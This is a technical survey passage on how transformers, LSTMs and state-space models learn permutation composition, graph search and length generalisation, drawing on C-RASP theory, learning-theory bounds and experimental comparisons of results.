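On average, a random permutation agrees with the correct one on one object, so its average factor is zero. A learner that knows fifteen of sixteen hidden permutations and guesses the last at random therefore does no better than chance on average. Knowing nine of the ten positions in a hidden parity similarly gives no advantage.

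The formula also gives the typical difference from chance for a completely random guess. The table shows this difference for five objects and the rough number of examples needed to detect it. That number is one divided by the square of the difference.

| Hidden permutations | Typical difference from chance | Examples needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 400 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 100,000 |
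| 8 | 0.00001 | 7 billion |
| 16 | $2\times10^{-10}$ | $3\times10^{19}$ |

The paper uses this to prove that a statistical-query learner given only the longest problems needs either exponentially many queries in $k$ or exponentially precise answers. With unlimited computation, on the order of $kN\log N$ examples would be enough to identify the hidden permutations.

The difficulty disappears when the training data also contain compositions of length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $k$. Gradient descent then needs on the order of $k^4N^6$ examples, apart from logarithmic factors. For $k=16$ hidden permutations of $N=5$ objects, that is about a billion examples. With high probability, the trained network is right on every possible input of that size.

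This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the shorter problems come with their own answers, which a learner trained only on the longest problems never receives.

### How each rung makes the next one learnable

The proof shows how short problems help. The network has one position for each pair of step $i$ and object $j$, which records where the visible permutation $\sigma_i$ sends $j$. At first, every position attends equally to all the others.

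For compositions of length 1, the answer for position $(i,j)$ is $\sigma_i(\pi_i(j))$. This answer always appears at position $(i,\pi_i(j))$, while any other position contains it in at most one example out of $N$. One gradient step therefore increases the attention to position $(i,\pi_i(j))$ much more than to any other position. This stores the hidden permutation in the attention weights.

Each position can now hold the result of a composition of length 1. The answer to a problem of length 2 is again at one particular position, where the second layer can find it in the same way. Later layers repeat the process.

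Until the first layer has learned something, it passes on the average over all positions, which contains no information about the answer, so the gradient for later layers is zero. Even when all lengths are mixed from the beginning, only the first layer changes in the first step, then the second layer can start to learn, and so on. A curriculum that starts with the easiest problems produces the same sequence of stages, so the order of the examples doesn't matter.

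In experiments that matched the theory, a five-layer network learned compositions of length 16 in five stages, and a four-layer network learned compositions of length 8 from mixed data. Another experiment used a more ordinary transformer, with feedforward layers, layer normalisation and learned symbol vectors, trained with the Adam optimiser. It learned compositions of length 4 from 100,000 examples of lengths 1, 2 and 4, but failed when all the examples had length 4.

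The two studies' findings about hard examples are compatible. Ye and colleagues got better results from their transformers without hard examples, but they removed graphs that the network had no good way to solve. Long compositions did no harm as long as shorter ones were included too, and the composition network has enough layers for the longest problems. The tasks also offer different shortcuts. Counting links is a fairly good guide to connectivity, but nothing comparable helps with a long composition, so a network that cannot learn it properly stays close to chance.

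### Learning to search a graph

Saldyt and Kambhampati's networks learned depth-first search on small graphs but failed on larger ones. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that with suitable training data a two-layer transformer can learn the search for all directed graphs of one fixed size, where each link can be followed in only one direction. The transformer writes down each point it visits, so it can look up where it has been and only has to choose the next move.

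Two layers matter because the input lists each link as two separate symbols, its start and its end. With a single layer, the final position cannot easily find the end that belongs to a given start. Ma and Sojoudi define a layer's size as the number of attention heads times the vector length times the number of bits per number. They prove that for graphs of $N$ points, a single layer must have size on the order of $N^2$, because it has to carry almost the whole table of links to the final position.

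With two layers, a size on the order of $N\log N$ is enough. The first layer copies the start of each link to the position of its end. The second has one head for moving forward and one for backtracking. The forward head finds the links that leave the current point, gives their ends a high score, and cancels the score of points already visited. The backtracking head gives a lower score to the point the search came from, so the search returns there only at a dead end.

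With more layers, the transformer can check further ahead. For $k\ge3$, Ma and Sojoudi construct a $k$-layer transformer that tests before every move whether the target is within $1+2^{k-3}$ steps, which is 3 steps for four layers and 129 for ten. The test doesn't guarantee the shortest path or a faster search in the worst case. These deeper networks are also constructed by hand, and the theorem about learning covers only two layers.

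All the training examples in that theorem come from one small graph, in which a short chain leads to a hub with several dead ends. Its points are numbered in every possible way, each equally often, so the gradient treats all points alike and the four trained matrices contain only eight different numbers throughout training. The score for moving forward grows about twice as fast as the score for backtracking, so moving forward correctly takes priority. As training continues, the error tends to zero on every directed graph with the same number of points. Ma and Sojoudi checked their proofs with Lean.

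A network for 16-point graphs was tested on 64,325 situations from 300 random graphs. It chose correctly in most of them after a training time of about 40 (the step size times the number of steps), but in some only after about 20,000. In these slower cases, the current point had an unvisited neighbour but also a link back to the point the search had come from. Both heads then gave that earlier point a positive score. The training graph contains no such links, so even a network that eventually learns the right rule is slowest to learn the situations its examples help with least.

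The starting weights also matter. Ma and Sojoudi set some of them slightly higher than others. If all of them start equal, the outcome depends on the definition of ReLU's derivative at zero. With the usual definition, the backtracking head never becomes active in exact arithmetic.

### Do ordinary transformers behave the same way?

The proofs leave out much of what ordinary training has to do. Ma and Sojoudi fix the first layer and train only the second layer's attention scores. The composition proof fixes the matrices that determine what each layer copies, and reads the answer for each length from a different layer. If those matrices also started at zero, their gradient would be zero, so the proof doesn't explain how a network would learn them. Ye and colleagues' theorems assume that no weights are negative and that training keeps the two-part form.

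The experiments with less simplified networks support the main conclusion that the same network and optimiser can succeed or fail depending on the data. These experiments are small, however. The composition experiment went up to length 4, and Ye and colleagues' "standard" transformer still had ReLU attention and one head per layer.

An earlier study, *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024), used a design closer to that of a language model. It trained six-layer transformers modelled on GPT-2 to find the next point on a path to a given goal. It measured difficulty by the *lookahead*, the number of steps of search needed to tell the right path from the wrong ones. In ordinary random graphs the lookahead is nearly always 1 or 2, and large lookaheads are exponentially rare. A transformer trained on such graphs did badly at larger lookaheads, including some that had occurred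 in its training data.

Saparov and colleagues then generated graphs with every lookahead from 1 to 20 equally often, designed so that simple shortcuts would not help. The same transformer became nearly perfect on these graphs and on two other kinds. They found that it used a method much like the one in Ye and colleagues' theory. For each point, the transformer stores a set of the points reachable from it, and each layer extends these sets by merging them. When training included only lookaheads up to 12, the transformer could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

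Rewriting the graphs as sentences, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", gave similar results.

In this case the ordinary random graphs contained too few hard examples, whereas in Ye and colleagues' experiments they contained too many that were beyond the network's capacity. A general rule to prefer easy or hard data would therefore fail in one of the two cases. Choosing well requires knowing roughly how the network could solve the task and how far its layers can reach. The ladder of compositions also requires someone to supply the correct answers to the shorter problems.

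Good data were also not always enough. Saparov and colleagues gave their transformers a practically unlimited supply of new examples, covering every level of difficulty, but the task became increasingly hard to learn as the graphs got larger, and adding parameters did not solve the problem. Letting the transformers write out intermediate steps made the task easier, but they still had difficulty with larger graphs.

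## Solutions that work at every input length

Saparov and colleagues' transformers could search only slightly further than they had in training. A perfect score at the trained lengths can't rule out such a failure, because infinitely many functions give the same answers on short strings. For example, a function that computes majority on strings of up to 50 bits and answers 0 on anything longer fits every training set of strings that short as well as true majority does. Success on longer strings therefore depends on which of these functions training produces.

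*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) defines the goal formally. A learner receives every string of length up to $N$, labelled by a target function $f$. It length-generalises on $f$ in the limit if, for every large enough $N$, it returns a description of $f$ that is correct at every length.

This requirement is weak. Work by E. Mark Gold from 1967 implies that a learner can meet it for any class of functions that a computer program can list. The learner goes through the list and returns the first function that fits the data. As $N$ grows, the data eventually rule out every wrong function that comes before the right one. If the list orders finite automata by number of states, strings of length up to $2c-2$ are enough to learn any automaton with $c$ states. Parity needs two states, so this learner would get it right at every length after seeing just the seven strings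 of length 0, 1 and 2. Transformers fail at parity even with far more data, so their training evidently favours a different kind of simplicity.

### Programs that count

C-RASP, the counting language introduced earlier, is an attempt to describe what is simple for a transformer. A program computes a value at every position $i$ of the string. It can check the symbol there, count the positions up to $i$ where some condition holds, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine conditions with AND and NOT. The answer is the value of the last condition at the last position.

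Majority takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
C_1(i)&=\#\{j\le i:\ x_j=1\}\\
C_0(i)&=\#\{j\le i:\ x_j=0\}\\
M(i)&:\ C_1(i)>C_0(i)
\end{aligned}$$

For 11010 the final counts are 3 and 2, so the majority is 1. Another short program checks whether brackets are balanced:

$$\begin{aligned}
A(i)&=\#\{j\le i:\ x_j \text{ is an opening bracket}\}\\
B(i)&=\#\{j\le i:\ x_j \text{ is a closing bracket}\}\\
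V(i)&:\ A(i)<B(i)\\
D(i)&:\ \#\{j\le i:\ V(j)\}=0\ \text{ and }\ A(i)=B(i)
\end{aligned}$$

The string "())(" has two brackets of each kind, but after three symbols it has more closing brackets than opening ones. $V$ is true there, so the program rejects the string. The program has depth 2 because it counts the positions where a condition about counts holds. The majority program has depth 1.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adds two kinds of operation that use positions. *Periodic* operations test, for example, whether a position's number is even. *Local* operations look a fixed distance back, for example at the previous symbol. Local operations let a program find which symbol followed earlier occurrences of the current one, as an attention pattern called an *induction head* does in transformers. This is enough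 to copy any string in which no symbol repeats.

### Why parity has no program

When a program without positional operations runs on a string of only 1s, a condition that checks only the current symbol is always true or always false. Its count either stays at zero or rises by one at every position, so any weighted sum of such counts changes by the same amount at every step. Comparing that sum with a fixed number gives a result that can change only a few times before it becomes constant. The same reasoning applies to counts of conditions that have become constant, so every condition in the program eventually becomes constant. Such a program therefore can't compute parity, which keeps alternating over 1, 11, 111 and so on.

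Periodic operations would let the program compute the parity of these strings of 1s, because it equals the parity of their length. The full proof therefore puts each 1 at the same position in a long block of 0s. The block length is a multiple of every period in the program, and it is too large for any local operation to reach from one 1 to the next. The positional operations then give the same results in every block, so they don't help count the blocks. As the number of blocks grows, the program's answer again stops changing, while the parity keeps alternating.

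### An idealised learner

The existence of a program does not show that a learner would find it. Huang and colleagues prove that one particular, idealised learner does.

A transformer with a separate vector for each position must be larger to handle longer inputs, so no single network covers all lengths. A *limit transformer* is a mathematical object that accepts inputs of any length and describes what a whole series of such networks has in common. Its attention scores contain an extra term that can depend on the two positions in any way. The guarantee requires this term to be local, meaning it depends only on the distance between the positions and is zero beyond some distance. It also requires the position vectors to be periodic, repeating after a fixed number of positions. Every C-RASP program with periodic and local operations has an equivalent limit transformer of this kind. Whether the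 reverse is true is an open question.

For each length $n$, the learner considers the transformers that are right on every input of length up to $n/2$. It selects one whose complexity is within $1/n$ of the lowest possible. The complexity measure adds up the number of layers and heads, the number of bits of precision, the size of the weights and the ranks of some matrices. It does not count the length of the vectors. It also includes the term

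$$\sum_{\text{layers, heads}}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n}\big|p_1^{\top}K^{\top}Q\,p_j\big|^2,$$

where $p_j$ is the vector for position $j$, and $K$ and $Q$ are the matrices that produce the attention scores. Each product is the part of a score that depends only on the two positions. The learner considers only transformers in which this part depends on the distance between positions, so comparing position 1 with all the others covers every case. A head that favours the previous position pays a small fixed cost, while one that favours more and more distances pays more and more.

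This term builds in the assumption that training doesn't create accidental attention between positions farther apart than any in the training data. Ordinary training has no such penalty, but Huang and colleagues argue that random starting weights have a similar effect, because most of these products start close to zero in a wide network.

Their main theorem says that two statements are equivalent:

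- A limit transformer with periodic position vectors and a local extra term computes the target.
- The complexity of the selected transformers stays bounded as $n$ grows, and from some length on, every selected transformer is right on all inputs up to length $n$, twice the longest training length.

The proof resembles Gold's. A bound on complexity leaves infinitely many transformers but only finitely many underlying algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner discards it once the training strings are that long. Most of the proof shows that the penalty on distant positions keeps the number of algorithms finite.

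The theorem also helps to identify tasks on which the guarantee fails. Huang and colleagues prove that when an input of length $2N$ is cut in half, the information these limit transformers use from the first half to process the second fits into a number of bits proportional to $\log N$. Copying an arbitrary string of $N$ bits requires all $N$ of them, so no such limit transformer can do it. Addition is impossible too, because adding zero to a number copies it. On such tasks, the learner can still succeed at twice the training length, but it fails repeatedly if the test length grows fast enough relative to the training length.

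Unlike SGD, this learner has every string up to length $n/2$, fits them all perfectly and finds almost the simplest fit. The theorem does not cover how any search would find that fit, and it gives no estimate of how long the training strings must be. Its networks also differ from standard ones in that they multiply attention scores by $\log n$, omit layer normalisation and may contain neurons that output a step function.

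A C-RASP program can compute sparse parity, such as the parity of the bits at ten fixed positions, because it can find each position by counting. The idealised learner is therefore guaranteed to learn this function eventually, but SGD has to find the ten positions from a gradient that hardly depends on which positions they are.

### How well C-RASP predicts experiments

Huang and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers with the AdamW optimiser on inputs of length up to 50. They chose the training settings by performance on lengths up to 100, so they tested length generalisation on lengths 101 to 150. An answer counted as correct only if every symbol was right. All eight tasks in the table are in TC0.

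| Task | C-RASP program exists | In AC0 | Transformers succeeded on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of bits | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority in three interleaved bit strings | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most frequent of 26 letters | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sorting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copying without repeated symbols | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copying with repeated symbols | No | Yes | No |
| Addition | No | Yes | No |
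| Parity | No | No | No |

If membership in a class predicts success, C-RASP is right on all eight tasks, TC0 on five and AC0 on only three.

They also tested 17 *regular languages*, sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. They found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. The transformers succeeded on longer strings for the 13 and failed for the other four. AC0 predicts the results much better here, with 15 of 17 correct. Over all 25 tasks, AC0 and TC0 each give 18 correct predictions.

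One of the four failures was on a surprisingly simple task, telling whether the last symbol other than 2 in a string of 0s, 1s and 2s is a 0. A two-state automaton can do this, and it is an example of the memory cells in Krohn and Rhodes's theorem. But counting symbols does not show which came last, and local operations miss the last 0 or 1 when a long run of 2s follows it. The transformers did handle brackets nested up to 12 deep, which a standard measure of the complexity of regular languages ranks as much harder.

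Positional operations also mattered, as the theory predicts. Transformers without position vectors succeeded on the tasks that have programs without positional operations. Even copying a string with no repeated symbols requires looking at the previous symbol, and these transformers failed to do it on longer strings.

These tests go up to only three times the training length, and Huang and colleagues chose the eight tasks partly because they could determine whether each one has a C-RASP program. We also can't tell from a task's membership in C-RASP how far a trained network's accuracy extends. Majority has a three-line program, but Zhu and Chiang's networks made errors on it at ten times the training length.

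### Two similar languages

Until 2026 there was no general method for deciding whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, August 2026) provides one for programs without positional operations. The paper begins with two languages that look almost the same. Strings in $(ab+bbaa)^*$ consist of the blocks $ab$ and $bbaa$ in any order, and $(ab+aabb)^*$ uses $aabb$ instead of $bbaa$. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols kept working on longer strings of the first language but not of the second.

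Counting explains the difference. Let $h$ be the number of a's so far minus the number of b's. In $(ab+bbaa)^*$, $h$ is 0 at the end of every block, but it doesn't always determine which letter can come next. Within a block, $h$ is −1 both after $b$, where the next letter must be b, and after $bba$, where it must be a.

The number of times $h$ has been −1, minus twice the number of times it has been −2, separates these two situations. Every $bbaa$ brings $h$ to −1 twice and to −2 once, and $ab$ brings it to neither, so complete blocks leave this count unchanged. It is therefore 1 after $b$ and 0 after $bba$, however many blocks came before.

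In $(ab+aabb)^*$, $h$ is 1 both after $a$, where either letter may follow, and after $aab$, where only $b$ may follow. A further count can't distinguish these two positions. It has to return to the same value after every block, or it will drift without limit and become useless on long strings. The block $aabb$ consists of an outer pair, the first $a$ and the last $b$, around an inner $ab$. The outer pair adds zero to the count, just as the block $ab$ does, because $h$ has the same values in both cases. The inner $ab$ must then add zero as well, so the count is the same after $a$ as after $aab$. The same argument rules out any count built on top of this one.

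Yang, Veseli and colleagues give a procedure that does this in general. It looks for counts that stay bounded and uses them to tell apart situations that the automaton has to distinguish, until no bounded count separates any more of them. A C-RASP program exists if and only if the procedure separates them all. The running time is polynomial in the number of different effects that strings can have on the automaton's state, which can itself be exponential in the number of states.

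The result also shows that the regular languages C-RASP can express are built from chains of automata that check brackets of limited depth, where each automaton can use the states of the ones before it. C-RASP can express neither the memory cells nor the restarting counters of Krohn and Rhodes's theorem.

To test the theory, Yang, Veseli and colleagues trained transformers without position vectors on 125 regular languages. The network had to give the state of the language's automaton after every symbol. A separator between symbols prevented it from reading the state off the current symbol. Training strings had up to 50 symbols and test strings up to 500. For languages in C-RASP, accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training length, and for the others it fell rapidly. The pattern was the same with 100,000 training strings instead of 10,000, and for 50 more complex languages with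 training strings of up to 200 symbols.

The main results show the best of many runs. For each language, the researchers considered only network designs with perfect accuracy at trained lengths and chose the one that did best on the longest strings. They then tried up to 1,000 random starting points to obtain five perfect runs. The successes therefore show that training can find solutions that work on longer strings, but not that it usually does. The failures are more convincing because even the best runs did not work on longer strings. Averages over the five runs showed the same split between successes and failures.

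These results are more encouraging than those of Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell, who reported in 2025 that transformers fail consistently outside a smaller class of languages. Yang, Veseli and colleagues point out that only three of the languages in that study were in C-RASP but outside the smaller class. Li and Cotterell also trained their networks on a different task, which was to classify whole strings as in the language or not.

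### How long the training strings must be

The guarantee for Huang and colleagues' learner holds once the training strings are long enough. For automata of complexity up to $c$, a length of $2c-2$ is enough. Chen, Ma and Li asked which other classes have a computable bound on the training length that suffices for every target of complexity up to $c$.

They prove that such a bound exists exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two descriptions define the same function. Given such an algorithm, one can check every pair of descriptions up to complexity $c$ and, for each pair that defines different functions, find the shortest string on which they differ. The length of the longest of these strings is the bound. Conversely, given a bound, one can decide whether two descriptions are equivalent by comparing them on all strings up to that length.

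For C-RASP programs of depth 1 whose constants are at most $T$, strings of length on the order of $T^2$ are enough. For a restricted class of depth-2 programs, the bound is a power of $T$ whose exponent grows with the number of counts. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that without these restrictions there is no computable bound, even for programs of depth 2.

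Their proof uses strings to do arithmetic. To multiply 2 by 3, write two x's and then three copies of a block:

$$xx\ \ zzywwv\ \ zzywwv\ \ zzywwv$$

A C-RASP program can check a multiplication by counting letters in a string. It checks that the letters come in the right order, that at every y the z's so far outnumber the w's so far by exactly the number of x's, and that at every v there have been as many z's as w's. In any string that passes, the number of z's equals the number of x's times the number of y's. For example, a passing string with two x's and three y's has six z's. Addition is easier to check, and one program can check several such calculations in the same string. So for any polynomial equation in whole numbers, there is a program that accepts some string if and only if the equation has a solution.

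In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide whether polynomial equations with integer coefficients have integer solutions. A computable bound on training length would give such an algorithm, because running the corresponding C-RASP program on all strings up to the bound would settle the question. No such bound therefore exists. The same result holds for transformers with fixed precision everywhere except inside attention, since they compute the same functions as C-RASP programs.

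For each target, some finite training length is still enough. But no general method can calculate that length from the size of the program, and in the worst case it grows faster than any computable function. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest this as one reason why transformers always fail at some length in practice, since the limit applies to every learner, including SGD, even with perfect data and perfect optimisation. However, the hard cases are programs that encode difficult equations. The theorem can't explain why accuracy on majority declines, because majority has a program of depth 1 with tiny constants, for which short strings are enough in principle.

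Programs that can only add counts do have a computable bound on the training length they need. They can check whether a count has reached a fixed number but cannot compare two growing counts, so they cannot compute majority. They correspond to transformers with fixed precision inside attention as well as elsewhere. The bound is exponential in the size of the program, and Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that it is the best possible. For example, a program that accepts only the string of 1,000,000 a's is short, because the number takes just 20 bits to write down, but a learner has to see that string to distinguish the program from one that accepts nothing.

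### Algorithmic capture

All these definitions require a network to handle longer inputs without further training. Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, consider this too strict, because attention becomes diluted on longer inputs even if the network has learned a correct method. They allow a little retraining. A transformer *captures* a task if, after initial training on inputs up to size $T_0$, it can reach the same accuracy at any larger size $T$ with only

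$$C_0\log(T/T_0)$$

additional examples. Each doubling of the input size then costs the same number of examples. If one doubling takes 100, going from size 50 to size 1,600 takes 500. An allowance that grew like a power of $T$ would let the network learn the task anew at each size.

In their experiments, the number of extra examples grew logarithmically with input size for sorting and for an induction-head task. It also did so on average for finding a given string of three symbols, though individual runs varied. The networks did not pass the test on three tasks: finding the shortest path between two points of a graph, finding the smallest set of links whose removal separates two points (equivalent to finding the maximum flow between them), and parsing sentences of a context-free grammar. For the two graph tasks, the number of extra examples rose faster and faster with input size, even in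 networks with 40 layers. The experiments can only suggest capture, because the definition covers every input size and the largest inputs tested were at most about 300 times the starting size.

Davidovich and Ringel also derive a limit on what infinitely wide transformers can capture. Such transformers can represent essentially any function, so the limit has to come from somewhere else, and they look at the cost of computing an answer. If the weights move very little during training, the trained network's output is a weighted sum over its $P$ training examples:

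$$f(X)=\sum_{\nu=1}^{P}\alpha_\nu K(X,X^{(\nu)}),$$

where $K$ measures how similar the network considers two inputs to be. One can estimate each similarity by random sampling, at a cost of about $T^3$ operations per sample. Under the capture test, $P$ grows only like $\log T$, and so does the number of samples needed. The total cost is therefore about $T^3(\log T)^2$.

This calculation is itself an algorithm for the task. If an infinitely wide transformer captures a task, some algorithm solves nearly all typical instances in time of order $T^{3+\epsilon}$, for any $\epsilon>0$. Such a transformer therefore cannot capture tasks that need more time. The limit falls to $T^{2+\epsilon}$ if networks of moderate width approximate the infinite one well enough, an assumption that Davidovich and Ringel support but do not prove in general. Under this assumption, the result also covers training in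 which the weights change substantially.

They count the failure on grammars as a success for the theory. The failure supports the theory only if the lower limit holds, because the proven limit allows time of order $T^3$, which is enough for the standard parsing method.

The bound does not explain the failures on graphs. Textbook algorithms find a shortest path among $T$ points in about $T^2$ steps, and Davidovich and Ringel note that their bounds permit both graph tasks. A task must fall within the bound to pass the test, but it may still fail. Davidovich and Ringel conjecture that very wide transformers mostly favour simple functions that depend on only a few parts of the input, which could lead to a tighter bound.

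## Recurrent networks and transformers on the same tasks

The training method alone cannot explain why transformers miss step-by-step solutions, because the same method finds them in recurrent networks. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how many training examples each kind of network needs. Their main task was adding a list of numbers modulo $m$. They used nine values of $m$ from 2 (which is parity) to 100, and lists of up to 5, 10, 20 or 30 numbers. They also studied composing permutations in S5.

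The transformer had six layers and followed the GPT-2 design. The LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what the state keeps, had one layer. The dense state-space model also had one layer. It multiplies its state by a matrix that depends on the current symbol, $h_t=A_{x_t}h_{t-1}$. All three models were trained with the Adam optimiser, using the same learning rates, batch size and limit of 250,000 steps.

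Each network learned from one of three training signals. For the list 2, 1, 0, 3, 4, the running sums modulo 5 are 2, 3, 3, 1, 0. With *outcome supervision* the network learns only from the final 0. With chain of thought it reads the whole list and then writes out all five sums. With per-token labels it has to give each sum as soon as it reads the corresponding number.

For every combination, Ebrahimi and colleagues searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs (three learning rates with five random seeds each) reached a loss below 0.0001 on new lists. The search took more than 200,000 training runs. The table shows the number of examples needed for lists of mixed lengths from 2 to 20.

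| Task | Training signal | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state-space model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Final answer only | Not learned | 64 | 38 |
| Parity | Chain of thought | 744 | 13,400 | Not learned |
| Parity | Per-token labels | 2,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Modulo 5 | Chain of thought | 1,700 | 68,100 | Not learned |
| Modulo 5 | Per-token labels | 2,000,000 | 80 | 10 |

To learn addition modulo 5, the transformer needs over a thousand times as many examples with per-token labels as with chain of thought. With chain of thought, it can add one number at a time to the previous sum. With per-token labels, it computes all positions at once, without access to its earlier answers, so it has to combine twenty numbers within six layers to get the twentieth answer.

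The recurrent networks show the opposite pattern. Per-token labels give the correct state after every symbol. Addition modulo 5 has only 25 combinations of a running sum and a new number, and ten lists averaging 11 numbers contain about 110 labels, so most combinations appear several times. A chain of thought suits these networks badly because it starts only after the list has ended. To write the running sums from the beginning, the network must have stored the whole list in a fixed-size state.

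When trained only on final answers, the transformer failed at all but the smallest tasks. The LSTM also could not learn addition modulo 5 at length 20 this way, but the dense state-space model learned it for lists of up to 30 numbers from about 1,100 examples.

### Does practice at one length help at another?

A network that has learned to add one number to a running sum can handle lists of any length. Examples of one length should then also help with other lengths. To test this, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared one network trained on all lengths up to $L$ with separate networks for each length. Their *sharing factor* is

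$$\kappa=\frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L}N_n^*}{N^*_{\text{joint}}},$$

where $N_n^*$ is the number of examples needed for length $n$ alone and $N^*_{\text{joint}}$ the number needed for all lengths together. A factor above 1 means that the lengths help each other. A factor near 1 means that the network learns each length separately, and below 1 the lengths interfere.

For addition modulo 5, the transformer's factor was near or below 1 with every training signal. With chain of thought, the transformer's most efficient format, the factor was only 0.28, so a single transformer needed about 3.6 times as many examples as all the separate ones combined. The LSTM and the dense state-space model had factors well above 1 with final answers or per-token labels, but only about 1 with chain of thought. The S5 results followed the same pattern, as did those for transformers modelled on Llama 3 and Pythia.

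One likely reason for the interference is that, when all lists have the same length, each number is always the same distance from where the chain of thought uses it. A transformer can learn that distance instead of a general way to find the next number. It needed 34 examples when every list had 30 numbers, but 1,700 when the lengths varied from 2 to 30.

The difference is even clearer when the training set starts with the shortest strings and adds longer ones only after those run out. For parity up to length 20, the LSTM then needed 13 strings labelled with final answers only, and all but one of them had two or three bits. The transformer needed about a million strings even with chain of thought, which is roughly the number of strings with 2 to 19 bits. It apparently had to see strings of every length on which it was tested.

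On lists twice as long as any in training, the transformers did no better than chance, while the recurrent networks were often perfect with per-token labels. The transformers' failure is less informative because the GPT-2 design uses a separate vector for each position, and the vectors for positions beyond the longest training list were never trained. The sharing factor avoids this problem because it uses only lengths that occur in training.

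### Why recurrence favours a reusable rule

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, and only its state carries information forward. It cannot go back to earlier input, so it must update its state at each step. Ebrahimi and colleagues call this tendency to update step by step an *induction bias*, after mathematical induction. Each step of every example trains the same update rule, so the network learns from short lists what it needs for long ones.

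A transformer can look back at the entire input at every position, so it can fit each length with a different computation. It also has no single place to keep a state. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) points out that a state that depends on the previous one has to be in a higher layer, so the network runs out of layers after enough updates. The doubling method needs far fewer layers, but training may not find it.

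Hidden parities are hard for recurrent networks too, because the gradient bound from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also applies to them. In the tasks compared here, by contrast, every symbol affects the answer, and the short examples reveal the rule.

### What recurrence costs

An LSTM has to compute its states in order, so training on a sequence of a thousand symbols requires a thousand successive state updates, whereas a transformer processes all thousand positions in parallel. Mozer and colleagues argue that tracking an arbitrary state indefinitely requires some sequential computation during training.

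A fixed-size state also limits recall. Bhattamishra (2026), *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models*, considers the task of returning the symbol at a requested position. A recurrent network needs a width proportional to the input length $n$, because it must store the whole input before it receives the requested position. A one-layer transformer needs a size that grows only as a power of $\log n$.

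Modern state-space models avoid much of the cost in training time by making the update linear in the state. Two such updates combine into one of the same form:

$$A_2(A_1h+b_1)+b_2=(A_2A_1)h+(A_2b_1+b_2).$$

A computer can therefore combine updates by the doubling method instead of waiting for the earlier states.

### Which state-space models can track state

The transition matrix $A$ mainly determines what such a model can track. If $A$ is diagonal or is the same for every input symbol, the model cannot compose arbitrarily long sequences of permutations of five objects, assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. This limit applies to Mamba, a widely used state-space model with diagonal transition matrices.

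The signs of the eigenvalues also matter. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches vectors that lie along a certain direction, and a negative eigenvalue also reverses them. Multiplying a number by −1 whenever a 1 arrives tracks parity through the number's sign, which multiplying by positive numbers never changes.

*Gated DeltaNet* uses matrices of the form $I-\beta kk^\top$, where $k$ is a vector of length 1 that depends on the input, multiplied by a factor that lets old information fade. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, illustrate the effect of $\beta$ with $k=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$:

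$$\beta=1:\ \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad \beta=2:\ \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix for $\beta=1$ replaces two stored numbers with their average, so the difference between them is lost. The matrix for $\beta=2$ swaps them, which is the operation needed to track permutations. The original design limits $\beta$ to at most 1. Allowing values up to 2 makes negative eigenvalues possible, which let a Gated DeltaNet represent any system with finitely many states.

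The proof that positive eigenvalues rule out parity assumes exact arithmetic. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* constructs a Gated DeltaNet with positive eigenvalues that uses rounding errors to tell whether a string of identical symbols has even length. This construction shows only that a solution exists, but trained networks also did better than expected in the paper's experiments. These networks had 275 million parameters, were trained on programs with 8 to 256 variable assignments, and were tested on programs with up to 64,000.

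Gated DeltaNets with and without negative eigenvalues remained accurate at every length when assignments replaced a variable's value or added a number to it modulo some maximum. When assignments could also swap variables, both kinds learned the training lengths, but only the networks with negative eigenvalues generalized to longer programs, up to roughly ten times as long. The transformers did not fully learn the programs with swaps even at the training lengths.

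A model may also fail to use an ability it has. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) describes a variant whose matrices can have negative eigenvalues, but the trained model did not learn any.

### Small errors that never go away

Even a state-space model with a suitable matrix has a weakness on long inputs. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove that linear updates cannot correct errors in the state. Take parity, with the vector $c_0$ representing "even" and $c_1$ "odd". Two 1s in a row should leave both unchanged. If the combined update is $F(h)=Ah+b$, then $F(c_0)=c_0$ and $F(c_1)=c_1$, and subtracting these equations gives

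$$A(c_1-c_0)=c_1-c_0.$$

The update therefore preserves any error in the direction that separates the two states. A nonlinear update can instead pull a slightly wrong state back towards the nearest correct one.

A trained network's small errors can then accumulate. If the two states are a distance of 1 apart and each step adds an error of 0.001 in the same direction, the state is halfway to the wrong state after 500 steps. In their experiments, Chung and colleagues could predict from such measurements roughly when accuracy would collapse.

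They trained networks on sequences of up to 60 symbols and recorded the longest test length, up to 1,000, at which accuracy was at least 90 per cent. The table shows the best result with one or two layers.

| Network | Update | Parity | Addition modulo 6 | Permutations of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Linear | 60 | 60 | Not learned |
| Mamba with negative eigenvalues | Linear | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
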